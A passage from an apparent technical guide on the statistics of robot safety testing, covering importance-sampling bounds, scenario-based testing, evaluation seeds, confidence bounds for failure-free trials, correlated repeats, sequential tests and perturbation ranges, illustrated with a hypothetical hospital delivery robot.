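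The testers draw a share α of the tests from that shape and the remaining 1 − α from the operating distribution. This mixture caps the correction factor at W = 1/(1 − α), because the testers sample every condition at least 1 − α times as often as it occurs in operation. With α = 0.15, no failure counts as more than 1.18 failures. The mixture also gives every condition in the operating distribution a nonzero probability of being tested, though a rare one may still not appear in a limited number of tests.

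Corrected results are no longer plain zeros and ones, so the usual confidence bounds for failure counts do not apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the average of the corrected results and V their variance. The middle term shrinks when targeted sampling makes the corrected results less variable. The last term depends only on the number of tests, the cap and the confidence level, and it makes the method unattractive for small campaigns. At 95% confidence with α = 0.15, it alone stays above 0.001 until the testers have run about 10,000 simulations.

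Dietrich and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems, the first of which was a car following another car. They calculated the supposedly safe set on the assumption that the car brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². The failures lay in a thin strip at the edge of the set. They estimated the failure probability at 0.00845 from a reference run of 100 million simulations. The gap between the new bound and this value shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests, while the gap for the plain sampling bound shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

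In the second case, a drone had to climb above 0.92 m within the first second and then stay between 0.92 m and 1.5 m until the five-second mark. After a million simulations, the new upper bound was 0.0138 and the bound from plain sampling was 0.0143, with a reference value of about 0.0137. The predicted failure region missed some failures, so a fairly small α was sensible here.

Both results favour the method, but neither involved rare failures. A failure probability of about 1% is ten times the limit in the hospital claim, and plain sampling works reasonably well at that level. The operating distributions were also declared rather than measured. For the car, the researchers treated all starting conditions in the set as equally likely, so 0.00845 is not the collision rate on any actual road. DNV acknowledges that the guarantee depends on an appropriate operating distribution and a simulator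 that represents the real system well enough.

Long tasks are harder to estimate. In these experiments, chance entered only through the starting conditions. If a simulated nurse makes a new random choice at each of 100 steps, the correction factor is the product of 100 ratios. A ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a factor of about 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives 0.00003, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer say in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) that existing methods do not scale to long tasks with many possible states, and they propose an algorithm that adapts the sampling to the current state. A hospital delivery that lasts several minutes is such a task.

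### Scenario-based and distance-based testing

Developers of automated vehicles disagree about whether to seek out difficult situations in testing. In distance-based testing, the vehicle drives as it would in normal use and testers count failures per mile. In scenario-based testing, they stage selected situations, most of them risky. Zhao and colleagues report that industry largely rejects distance-based testing, which needs millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate a very low crash rate. But Zhao and colleagues doubt that scenario-based testing always makes vehicles safer.

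Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two purposes of testing. In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults to remove, from operational testing, which assesses how reliable the software already is. They judge debugging by how reliable the software is after repairs rather than by the number of faults found. Zhao and colleagues adapt their model to vehicles.

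In its simplest form, the vehicle has one fault, which causes failure with probability q in a scenario drawn from the operating distribution. If testing triggers the fault, the developers remove it completely and the failure probability drops to 0. Otherwise it stays at q. After t scenarios met in normal driving, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

In scenario-based testing, the testers divide the conditions into n groups and run tᵢ tests in group i, each of which reveals the fault with probability dᵢ. The expected failure probability is then

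q(1 − d₁)^t₁ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

The comparison can favor either approach, as the hospital robot shows. Suppose testers at site A can run at most 300 deliveries, and a fault causes contact in 2% of deliveries past the blind doorway and nowhere else. In normal use, the fault causes contact once in 5,000 deliveries, so the testers have a 94% chance of missing it in 300 ordinary deliveries. If they instead run 100 deliveries in each of the three conditions, that chance falls to 13%.

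Now suppose the fault makes the robot swerve at reflections on a polished floor, and causes contact in 1% of deliveries along empty corridors but none elsewhere. Testing with ordinary deliveries, 90% of which are along empty corridors, has a 7% chance of missing this fault. Dividing the tests evenly among the conditions puts two thirds of them where the fault cannot occur, which raises the chance of missing it to 37%.

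According to Zhao and colleagues, if a fault is confined to one of n groups, scenario tests divided evenly among the groups do better than ordinary driving when that group makes up much less than 1/n of normal use, and worse when it makes up much more. If the fault is spread evenly over all groups, scenario tests do better only if each test is more likely to trigger the fault than an ordinary scenario is.

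The model is deliberately simple. Real software has many faults, and repairs can be incomplete or introduce new ones. Experienced testers using scenario-based testing would also concentrate on doorways from the start instead of dividing their tests evenly. The examples disprove that one method is always better, but they cannot show which is better for a given robot.

Scenario tests and ordinary driving differ less as ways to estimate a failure probability than the dispute suggests. Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario tests can support an estimate if the testers also specify the probability of each group of scenarios and the distribution within it. Ordinary driving provides those frequencies automatically for the places and times where it happens, and it includes conditions that nobody thought to list. However, the rarest dangerous conditions hardly ever appear in it.

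A failure probability per scenario differs from one per trip, so a reader should check which unit each number uses before comparing them. If a delivery robot passes five blind doorways on a trip, with an independent contact probability of 0.02 at each, it hits someone on 9.6% of trips. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether scenarios, trips or missions are the best unit for vehicles.

### If nobody knows the operating distribution

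One objection is that these calculations depend on weights that nobody has. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* calls it difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact profile before release. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues add that the distribution changes as new roads open and others close for repairs, and they list estimating it as an unsolved problem. Hospitals also change, and last year's log is out of date once a ward moves to another floor.

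Testers can choose tests that work tolerably well for a range of possible profiles instead of the best tests for one. The 2013 paper proposes this for software, having shown that a test plan designed for one profile can perform poorly under another. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, recommend extra tests of rare conditions, so that underestimating their weight affects the confidence bound less.

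The claim also doesn't need exact weights. If a hospital knows only that at most 5% of its deliveries pass the blind doorway and at most 40% meet a busy corridor but no blind doorway, the failure probability is at most 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.002 + 0.55 × 0.0001, or about 0.0019. If the hospital knows nothing about the weights, the limit is the worst conditional failure probability, 0.02. The maker, who knows the robot, can publish the conditional probabilities and let each hospital apply its own weights. This seems better than a single average in any case, since each hospital knows its own corridors.

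Reporting one failure rate from a mixed set of tests without explicit weights still weights each condition by its share of the tests, whether or not those shares resemble any hospital's. DNV makes the related point about assumptions in general that a conditional result is still useful evidence if others can examine and challenge the conditions.

The objection is much harder to answer for conditions missing from the list. The weights of the listed conditions add up to 1, so an unlisted condition, such as a pane of glass or a wheeled bed, gets no weight. An assessor could add a category for "anything else". If none of the 200 logged deliveries belonged to it, the formula of Tunctürk and colleagues with s = 2 would still allow it a weight of up to 2/202, or about 1%. If the robot always failed in such cases, this category alone would add up to about 0.01 to the failure probability, ten times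 the limit in the claim. To reduce that to 0.001, the hospital would need a log of about 2,000 deliveries with none in this category, and even then the limit would leave no room for failures in the listed conditions.

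## Random seeds, repeated runs and how many are needed

Testers draw tests from a distribution of conditions, and in simulation a random seed determines the draws. Test reports often give a number of seeds, but "seed" can mean three different things.

### Three kinds of seed

| Seed | What it determines for the hospital robot | What testers learn by varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The initial values of the robot's neural network and the order of its training data | How much robots trained by the same method differ |
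| Configuration seed | The floor, the load, the corridor and the person at the doorway | How the robot performs across the conditions the generator can produce |
| Noise seed | Sensor noise, the nurse's hesitation and the planner's random choices during a run | How often one configuration ends in contact |

You can't tell from a seed's number whether it is a training seed or an evaluation seed. For example, 42 is one of five training seeds in *DexDuet* (2026), a study of two-handed manipulation, but one of three evaluation seeds in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026). In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, it sets the simulator's starting state and the order of tasks for policies that other groups had already trained. A policy is the program, usually a neural network, that chooses a robot's actions.

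Five evaluation seeds for one trained policy therefore provide no evidence about retraining. If the maker retrains the hospital robot's network with a new seed, the result is a new system version, even if the data and method stay the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how much the training seed can matter. Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained five learning algorithms on six simulated tasks, changing only the seed, and the results varied too much between seeds for a reliable comparison of the algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues later found that, on Atari games, comparing averages from five training runs per task gave a false positive more than half the time.

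One training seed is enough for a claim about a single release, because the hospital receives only one trained network. Several seeds are necessary when the claim is about a training method, or when the maker wants to retrain the network without repeating all the tests.

Repeating an evaluation with different seeds can also capture less variation than it appears to. In one test, Wang and colleagues ran each policy on the same 10,030 configurations under all three seeds. One policy succeeded in 85.3% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. That deviation measures how much the score varied across repeats of the same configurations. Different configurations could change the score by much more, and Wang and colleagues state that their deviations are not confidence intervals.

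### Published seeds form a finite test set

*BiDex-100* (2026), a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, uses seeds 0 and 1 for familiar conditions and seeds 2 and 3 for changed ones, with 25 episodes per seed. The task, seed and episode number determine where each object lies. Every task therefore has 50 object placements under familiar conditions and 50 under changed ones, and they are the same for every user. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it also makes the benchmark a fixed list of tests.

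Developers can run a published list of test configurations while they are still changing the software. Suppose the maker of a hospital robot publishes 3,000 configurations and keeps changing the software until the robot passes all of them. The robot could still fail in one out of a hundred new configurations. A failure probability calculated from the list would be too low, because the maker chose this version of the software for its results on the list.

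The remedy is to draw new configurations after the software is final. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) did this with real furniture in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*. Their program uses a seed to arrange doors, drawers and empty spaces in an IKEA shelf, and any laboratory can rebuild the same shelf from the seed. Entrants know the rules for generating shelves but not which shelves they will face. A laboratory could still draw several sets and report only the easiest, so Gläßer and colleagues require a central service to prevent this.

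### When the same seed gives different runs

A seed makes a run repeatable only if nothing else varies. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that simulated road users' paths deviated significantly between repeated tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, even with the same starting conditions and sequence of events.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), whose cases include a small rover, lists several causes of differences between repeated runs. The physics calculation and the rendering of camera images can vary, and concurrent processes may finish in a different order each time.

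The software under test can also make runs differ. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulation and could not fully reproduce many of the failures it found. It gives Apollo's nondeterminism as one of the main reasons. The simulator also became slower and less responsive over a long series of tests, so a late run could differ from an early one with the same inputs.

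Testers who want to investigate a failure should therefore save a full record of the run as well as its seed. They should also check where the variation comes from. If a busy server slows the robot's planner while the simulated nurse keeps walking, the robot may hit her because of a delay that would not occur on its own computer.

### The bound for failure-free tests

Suppose the hospital robot hits someone with probability p in each delivery, deliveries are independent, and testers draw them from the operating distribution. The chance that the robot hits no one in n deliveries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that chance is 37%, so 1,000 deliveries without a hit are weak evidence that the robot hits someone in fewer than one delivery per 1,000.

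For 95% confidence, the testers need enough deliveries that a robot at the limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is 2,995 deliveries for p = 0.001. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is always roughly 3/p. A limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many deliveries.

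Solving for p instead gives the upper confidence bound after n failure-free tests, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives the bound for typical test sizes as 13.9% after 20 tests and 5.8% after 50.

A robot that fails in one delivery out of ten has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give a two-sided 95% interval in which the true success rate could be as low as 83.2%. The one-sided lower bound is higher because a two-sided interval divides the 5% error between its two ends. A safety claim needs only an upper limit on the failure rate, so the one-sided bound is enough.

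If some tests fail, the exact method of Clopper and Pearson (1934) extends the same reasoning. For k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures. It falls as p rises, and the bound is the point where it reaches 5%. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which is the failure-free case.

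One contact raises the number of deliveries needed to support the hospital limit from 2,995 to 4,742, and two raise it to 6,294. If testers see two contacts in 3,000 deliveries, the observed rate of 0.0007 is below the limit, but the upper bound of 0.0021 is above it.

The more familiar margin of error, which uses the standard error √(Ŝ(1 − Ŝ)/n) for a success rate Ŝ observed over n trials, is unsuitable here because it is zero after 20 successes in 20 trials. Gao and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, or the similar Wilson interval, when the success rate is close to 0 or 1.

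Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to road vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse. Kalra and Paddock estimated that this would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A hospital robot's maker has an easier task, partly because the claim concerns any contact, and contacts are far more frequent than deaths.

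### A campaign with 20 runs per configuration

In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100,000 simulated tests of an indoor robot, with 20 runs planned for every configuration. The repeated runs let a reader separate failures that happen every time from those that happen only sometimes.

Their framework starts from a file that specifies the scenario, the permitted values of its parameters, the constraints between them, the number of runs and the functions that evaluate the results. The file also lists the generators, in order, and their random seeds. In one example, the first generator creates a floor plan, the second adds a path through it, and the third places obstacles along the path. Each generator takes the partial configurations from the previous step and adds its own part for every listed value. With the same file and seeds, the framework always produces the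 same configurations. If it cannot fit the requested obstacles into a corridor, it records a failure to build the configuration rather than a failure of the robot.

Pasch and colleagues tested a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, with Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation program. They used five maps. One was based on a 7,000 m² university building, and the other four were artificial, including one of a hospital-like lobby. The 5,480 configurations form three sets, each with its own failure criterion.

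| Set | Configurations | A run fails if | Successful runs | Share of failures from configurations that failed in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,816 | The robot strays too far from a reference path, relative to the path's length | 98.1% | 35% |
| Robustness | 1,792 | Its summed error in estimating its own position exceeds 0.3 m | 82.8% | 33% |
| Safety | 1,872 | It comes closer to an obstacle than a minimum distance | 61.2% | 94% |

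The success rates cannot be ranked, because a run that counts as a failure in one set might count as a success in another. For example, a robot could follow the reference path closely and still come too near a box.

The last column is more informative. In the safety set, 9,463 of the 10,065 failed runs came from configurations in which every run failed. According to Pasch and colleagues, these failures occurred with many obstacles or a moving one. An engineer can rerun such a configuration and expect it to fail again. In the robustness set, which added sensor noise and the loss of laser messages, two thirds of the failures came from configurations that the robot sometimes passed.

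In the performance set, runs of the same configuration also had different outcomes, even without added sensor faults. Of its 609 failures, 395 came from configurations in which at least one other run succeeded. Testers who ran each configuration only once would have missed some of these problems and might have mistaken others for permanent ones.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a single configuration's success rate. Pasch and colleagues calculate a 95% margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. That is precise enough for their aim of distinguishing a configuration with a success rate below 20% from one above 80%, but far too coarse to show that contact at a particular doorway is rare.

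### Why 61.2% is not an operating rate

Pasch and colleagues count a run in the safety set as a failure if the robot comes too close to an obstacle, so the 39% failure rate does not mean that this robot would have an accident in 39% of its missions. They set the minimum distance by adding the robot's radius, the obstacle's radius and a stopping distance of 0.05 m, and they measure the obstacle's radius from the centre of a cube to its corner. If they also measure the robot's distance from centre to centre, a robot that passes the flat side of a 0.8 m cube with a 20 cm gap still fails.

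Second, the testers chose the mix of conditions to provoke violations. They placed boxes directly on the planned path or up to 0.3 m from it, at densities of up to three per 5 m. In some configurations, another box appeared on the path one or two metres ahead of the robot. They planned 20 runs for every configuration, regardless of how common it would be in a real building, so the average would first need reweighting to match a building's operating distribution.

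The published success rate also omits some runs, as the safety set should contain 37,440 but the analysis covers only 25,966. Pasch and colleagues exclude startup failures as unrelated to navigation, but they do not itemise the 11,474 missing runs. The success rate would be 42% if all the missing runs had counted as failures and 73% if all had counted as successes. A hospital needs to know how many runs the testers excluded and why, even if it might reasonably ignore a robot that never leaves its charging station when counting contacts.

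### Repeats and new configurations

Twenty runs in one configuration are weaker evidence than one run in each of 20 configurations. If a robot hits a box in the first run because the corridor is too narrow for its planned turn, it will probably hit the box again in the second run, which therefore adds little information about other corridors.

Gläßer and colleagues express this with a formula. If testers run J repeats in each of K configurations, the variance of the average success rate is

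(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² measures how much the true success rate differs between configurations, and B measures the chance variation between runs of one configuration. More repeats shrink only the second term, so even with unlimited repeats the variance cannot fall below σ²/K. Only more configurations can reduce it further.

The correlation ρ between runs of the same configuration is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between configurations. It is 0 if all configurations are equally difficult and 1 if each configuration always gives the same result. The K × J runs are then worth as much as

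N = KJ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 100 configurations, 20 runs each and ρ = 0.5, this gives 2,000 / 10.5, or about 190. A thousand repeats per configuration would raise it only to about 200. With the same budget of 2,000 runs, the testers could have tried 2,000 configurations once each and obtained the full 2,000 independent results.

The published counts from the RoboVAST safety set allow an estimate of ρ for a real campaign. The total variance of its pass-or-fail results is 0.612 × 0.388, or about 0.24. Only configurations with mixed results contribute within-configuration variance, and their 602 failures make up 2.3% of all analysed runs. That variance is therefore at most about 0.025, roughly a tenth of the total, so ρ must be about 0.9 or higher. At 0.9, the 25,966 runs are equivalent to about 2,100 independent ones. The effective number is probably lower still, because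 the configurations share five maps and many of their paths.

The loss matters most for failure-free tests. Suppose the hospital robot completes 20 deliveries in each of 100 randomly drawn configurations without touching anyone. If a tester treats these as 2,000 independent deliveries, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%. But if the robot always fails in 2.9% of configurations and never in the others, it has about a 5% chance of passing the whole campaign, because that is the chance that none of the 100 draws is a failing configuration. Without assumptions about correlation, the upper bound is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 3.0%, which is 20 times higher.

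Testers who have seen no failures cannot estimate ρ from their results, so the correlation formula does not resolve this. To support a failure-rate limit of one in 1,000 without assuming anything about ρ, they need 2,995 different configurations, and repeating runs of the same configuration does not strengthen the guarantee.

Repeats are still useful for diagnosis, and they can be worthwhile when new configurations take a lot of work to set up. Gläßer and colleagues needed three days for about 150 trials with one of their robots, and each new configuration required rebuilding a shelf. In a simulator, a run in a new corridor usually takes little more effort than another run in the old one.

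Deliveries can also depend on each other without sharing a configuration. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each run contains several jobs with no reset between them, so an earlier job affects the starting conditions of later ones. Its evaluation section recommends using the run as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence between jobs. Similarly, if the hospital robot makes 40 deliveries in a shift, a misaligned sensor or a badly parked trolley could affect all of them, so counting them as independent would overstate the evidence.

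### Comparing two robots on the same configurations

Differences between test configurations can hide which of two robots is better. Gläßer and colleagues compared a Stretch 3 with a Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in laboratories in two countries. The robots made 568 attempts to open doors and drawers, but on only six to eight shelves per robot and task. Over all shelves, Spot was clearly better, opening 87.9% of the drawers against Stretch's 63.5%. But Spot opened only 65.0% on one subset of shelves, while Stretch opened 70.7% on another. A laboratory that tested Spot only on the first subset and Stretch only on the second would have wrongly ranked Stretch higher.

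If both robots are tested on the same shelves, a difficult shelf lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference between them mostly cancels out. Gläßer and colleagues estimated that the smallest gap they could reliably detect for drawers was 23.2 percentage points with separate shelves and 18.3 points if half the shelves were shared. Detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many shelves.

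The calculation assumes that a hard configuration is equally hard for both robots. This assumption is more plausible for two software releases of one robot than for a wheeled robot and a legged one. The hospital robot's maker could reuse a fixed set of configurations to compare releases and draw new ones for the safety claim.

Even with good pairing, comparing rare failures takes many runs. If an update halved the contact probability from 0.001 to 0.0005, the maker would need about 47,000 independent deliveries with each release to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

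### Stopping a test early

Testers often look at the results while a campaign is running and stop once the results are good. Ordinary confidence bounds assume that the number of tests was fixed in advance. *AnyRank* (2026) explains that stopping in response to the results raises the false positive rate unless the method corrects for it.

A hospital tester might plan 2,995 deliveries and require that none involve a contact. After one contact, she extends the campaign to 4,742 deliveries, the right number for a test that allows one contact. After a second, she extends it to 6,294. Each step uses a valid 95% bound, but together they give an unsafe robot three chances to pass. A robot with a contact probability just above 0.001 would pass at one of the three points about 9.4% of the time, almost twice the intended 5%.

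One simple correction divides the permitted error equally among the planned looks. With three looks, the first would require 4,093 failure-free deliveries instead of 2,995. The tester must decide on the looks before the campaign begins.

More efficient methods exist for comparing two policies. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose one called N-SCORE that allows testers to check the result after every trial. It begins with an evidence score of 1. In each trial, both policies perform the task and receive marks between 0 and 1, r₀ for the old policy and r₁ for the new one. The method then multiplies the score by

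1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the tester continues. When it does reach 20, the tester can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the new policy is better.

With ξ fixed at 0.5, for example, a trial in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5. Eight such trials in a row bring it to 25.6 and end the test. A trial in which only the old policy succeeds halves the score, and one in which both have the same result leaves it unchanged. The actual method adjusts ξ during the test so it can reach a decision sooner.

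N-SCORE also accepts partial credit. A policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, but partial credit separates them quickly. Snyder and colleagues evaluated the method on more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated runs. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of runs and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential methods for pass-or-fail results, though a typical comparison would save less.

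For a safety claim, partial marks could be based on how close the robot came to a person. They might quickly show that one release keeps a greater distance than another. But a greater average distance does not guarantee fewer contacts, since a robot could give most people more room and still hit those who step out of a blind doorway. Comparing the releases also does not put an upper bound on either one's probability of failure.

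Sequential methods need independent trials, just as fixed-sample methods do. If the outcomes of the 40 deliveries in a shift depend on each other, the tester should update the score after each shift rather than after each delivery.

### What researchers report

Published robot experiments rarely include as many trials as a safety claim needs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands, of which 89 report experiments with a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 give no number of trials. Another 39 give the number per task or condition, and the median is 15. If a robot succeeded in all 15 trials, its failure probability could still be as high as 18%. Most of the remaining 31 papers give only a total for the whole experiment, which doesn't show how many trials support each result.

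About two thirds of the papers from 2025 onward give a trial count, up from three fifths of earlier ones, but the median has stayed near 20 trials per condition since 2024.

Simulation makes it easier to run many episodes, although researchers don't always do so. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task. With so few, a success rate near 50% on a single task has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. *RoboLab* therefore uses these results only for averages over many tasks and recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task.

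*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes similar minimums for real robots, including 100 trials to estimate a success rate to within ten points and 57 matched pairs to detect a 20-point difference between two policies. It also asks researchers who report training costs to use three training seeds and give the results as a range, because three seeds are too few for a confidence interval. For tests on unfamiliar objects, it counts objects rather than trials, for the same reason that the hospital robot's testers should count configurations.

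Nobody has yet run the full protocol. Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, before repairs and scoring. That would be a large effort for a paper on robot hands, but the protocol measures how well a robot performs its task rather than its safety. Even 100 trials without a failure could only support a claim that the failure probability is below 3%, which is 30 times the limit in the hospital claim.

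## Perturbation ranges in the physical environment

A configuration seed can only pick values that the scenario model allows, so someone has to decide how slippery the simulated floor may become and how heavy the load may be. A perturbation is a deliberate change in one test condition, such as friction, lighting or the robot's mass, from a reference value. The perturbation range gives the limits of that change, and the severity is its size in a particular test. Some testers give severity in physical units, such as a camera turned by 5 degrees. Others rate it from 1 to 5, but a hospital can learn little from these ratings unless the testers also publish what each level means.

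### Three readings of a friction range

Suppose a maker claims that the hospital robot is "safe for friction between 0.4 and 0.8". Let θ(μ) be the probability of contact during a delivery on a floor with friction coefficient μ, and let the limit be 0.001, as before. The claim can be read in at least three ways.

| Reading | In symbols | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on average over the range | ∫ θ(μ) p(μ) dμ ≤ 0.001, where p is the distribution of friction in operation | Deliveries on floors drawn from p |
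| Safe at each tested value | θ(μᵢ) ≤ 0.001 for each tested value μ₁, …, μₖ | Enough deliveries at every tested value |
| Safe at every value | θ(μ) ≤ 0.001 for all μ from 0.4 to 0.8 | Tests, plus a reason why the values in between cannot be worse than the limit |

Suppose the robot's traction control vibrates on floors with friction between 0.54 and 0.56, and the robot hits someone in 1% of deliveries on those floors and never on any others. If all values in the full range are equally common, 5% of deliveries take place on such floors, so the average contact probability is 0.0005 and the first reading is true. The second reading is also true, because tests at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 will produce no contacts. The third is false, because the contact probability at 0.55 is ten times the limit. In a hospital that has just laid vinyl with a friction of 0.55 everywhere, the first reading is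 false too, although the five tested values still produce no contacts.

The claim about the average needs 2,995 contact-free deliveries for 95% confidence, each on a freshly drawn floor. The claim about five tested values needs more, because if each of five separate bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by allowing each bound only a 1% chance of error. The testers then need 4,603 contact-free deliveries per value, or 23,015 in total.

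Deliveries at those five values, however many, cannot establish the third reading without an argument about the values in between. Stopping distance falls as friction rises, so without the vibration, which is a second way to fail, stopping too late would be the only way to hit someone and tests at 0.4 would cover the whole range. The maker could instead argue that the contact probability changes slowly, say by at most 0.0004 for every 0.1 of friction. Every value in the range lies within 0.05 of a tested one, so a bound of 0.0008 at each tested value would then be enough. But the test results alone cannot show that the probability changes this slowly, because a narrow spike between two tested values would not affect them.

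A robot can pass tests at several points in a range and still fail between them. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, pushed a simulated two-legged robot every two seconds as it walked. It stayed upright for at least 100 trials at each of three speeds: 0.2 m/s backwards, stepping on the spot, and 0.4 m/s forwards. At 0.2 m/s forwards, between the last two, it fell in two of five trials.

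### CORE-RL and its grid of noise settings

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose an acceptance test in *CORE-RL* for buyers who can run a vendor's policy but cannot inspect it. Their motivating case is telephone network control, but they tried the test on simulated robots. An episode fails if the robot misses its goal or its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. A policy passes at a given setting if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%.

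GS and colleagues trained four policies for each of three tasks, each policy with a different algorithm. In SafetyPointGoal and SafetyCar, a small robot drives to a goal, and in SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. They distorted the policy's observations with sensing noise and its commands with actuation noise. Both are scaled to the physical range of each variable, so 0.10 means a tenth of that range. They combined three levels of each noise into nine settings and ran 10,000 episodes at each. To have 90% confidence in all nine bounds together, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which allowed each bound about a 1.1% chance of error.

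On SafetyPointGoal, the policy with the fewest failures in the noise-free test had these failure rates under Gaussian noise:

| | No sensing noise | Sensing noise 0.05 | Sensing noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No actuation noise | 2.9% | 39% | 67% |
| Actuation noise 0.05 | 3.1% | 40% | 67% |
| Actuation noise 0.10 | 3.0% | 40% | 68% |

Actuation noise has little effect here, but sensing noise severely degrades the policy's performance. Sensing noise also changes how policies rank. Another policy failed four times as often as this one without noise, but failed in only 38% of episodes with both types of noise at 0.10.

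The three settings without sensing noise pass and the other six fail. GS and colleagues describe the passing settings as a certified region, but their correction covers only the nine tested settings, so the result doesn't certify the settings between them. The failure rate rises above 5% somewhere between sensing noise of 0 and 0.05, but the grid doesn't show where. A buyer needs results for that range because every real sensor has some noise.

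They also give a lower bound on the average reward, a score for how well the robot does its task. If an episode's total reward always lies between a and b, the bound from N episodes is

average reward − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

where δ is the permitted error. With 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.011, the square root is 0.015. The policy in the table has an average reward of about 22 without noise and a lower bound of −278. A gap of 300 implies an assumed reward range of 20,000, although the four policies' averages in the published comparison all lie between about 0.6 and 27. With both noises at 0.10, the same policy gets a bound of −299, so the bound barely distinguishes a policy that fails in 3% of episodes from one that fails in 68%. Reducing the gap to 3 would take 10,000 times as many episodes. A tighter limit on the possible reward would be a cheaper remedy, if the evaluator can justify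 one.

### What the other CORE-RL perturbations show

For SafetyCar, GS and colleagues also scaled the robot's mass and the floor friction to 75%, 100% and 125% of normal, giving nine combinations. The policy trained with the same algorithm as the one in the table failed the test in all nine, although its measured failure rate was below 5% in eight of them. In this scheme, a "fail" often means only that 10,000 episodes were too few to show that the failure rate is below the threshold.

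Verdicts can also be misleading near the threshold. GS and colleagues conclude that this policy is unreliable when its commands arrive late, but in their detailed results it fails the test with no delay, at a failure rate of 4.6%, and passes with the longest delay, five time steps, at 4.2%. The delay made little difference to the failure rate, which is not clear from the verdicts alone.

A change labelled "hard" can cause fewer failures than one labelled "mild". One policy failed in 4.6% of episodes with the normal arrangement of the car's surroundings, 19% with a "mild" change of layout and 16% with a "hard" one. For another policy, the rates were 20%, 91% and 68%. Testing only the hard layout, expecting it to cover the mild one, would have understated the failure rate for both policies.

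Severities may not be comparable even when they are given as numbers. On SafetyPointGoal, adversarial disturbances of up to 0.06 did not affect the policy in the table, which failed 2.7% to 3.1% of the time, but random Gaussian noise of 0.05 raised its failure rate to 39%. GS and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two kinds of noise may use different scales, or the attack may have been weak.

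The safety budget affects the verdict at least as much as the noise does. Under those same disturbances, the policy's upper bound averaged 3.3% with a budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25. GS and colleagues had trained the policy with a limit of 25 on average cost.

### Claims about a region

CORE-RL concentrates its runs on a few settings, while Weng and colleagues spread theirs over many. They report a set of conditions in which a robot is probably safe, which they call an almost safe set, and an upper limit on how often the robot fails under those conditions.

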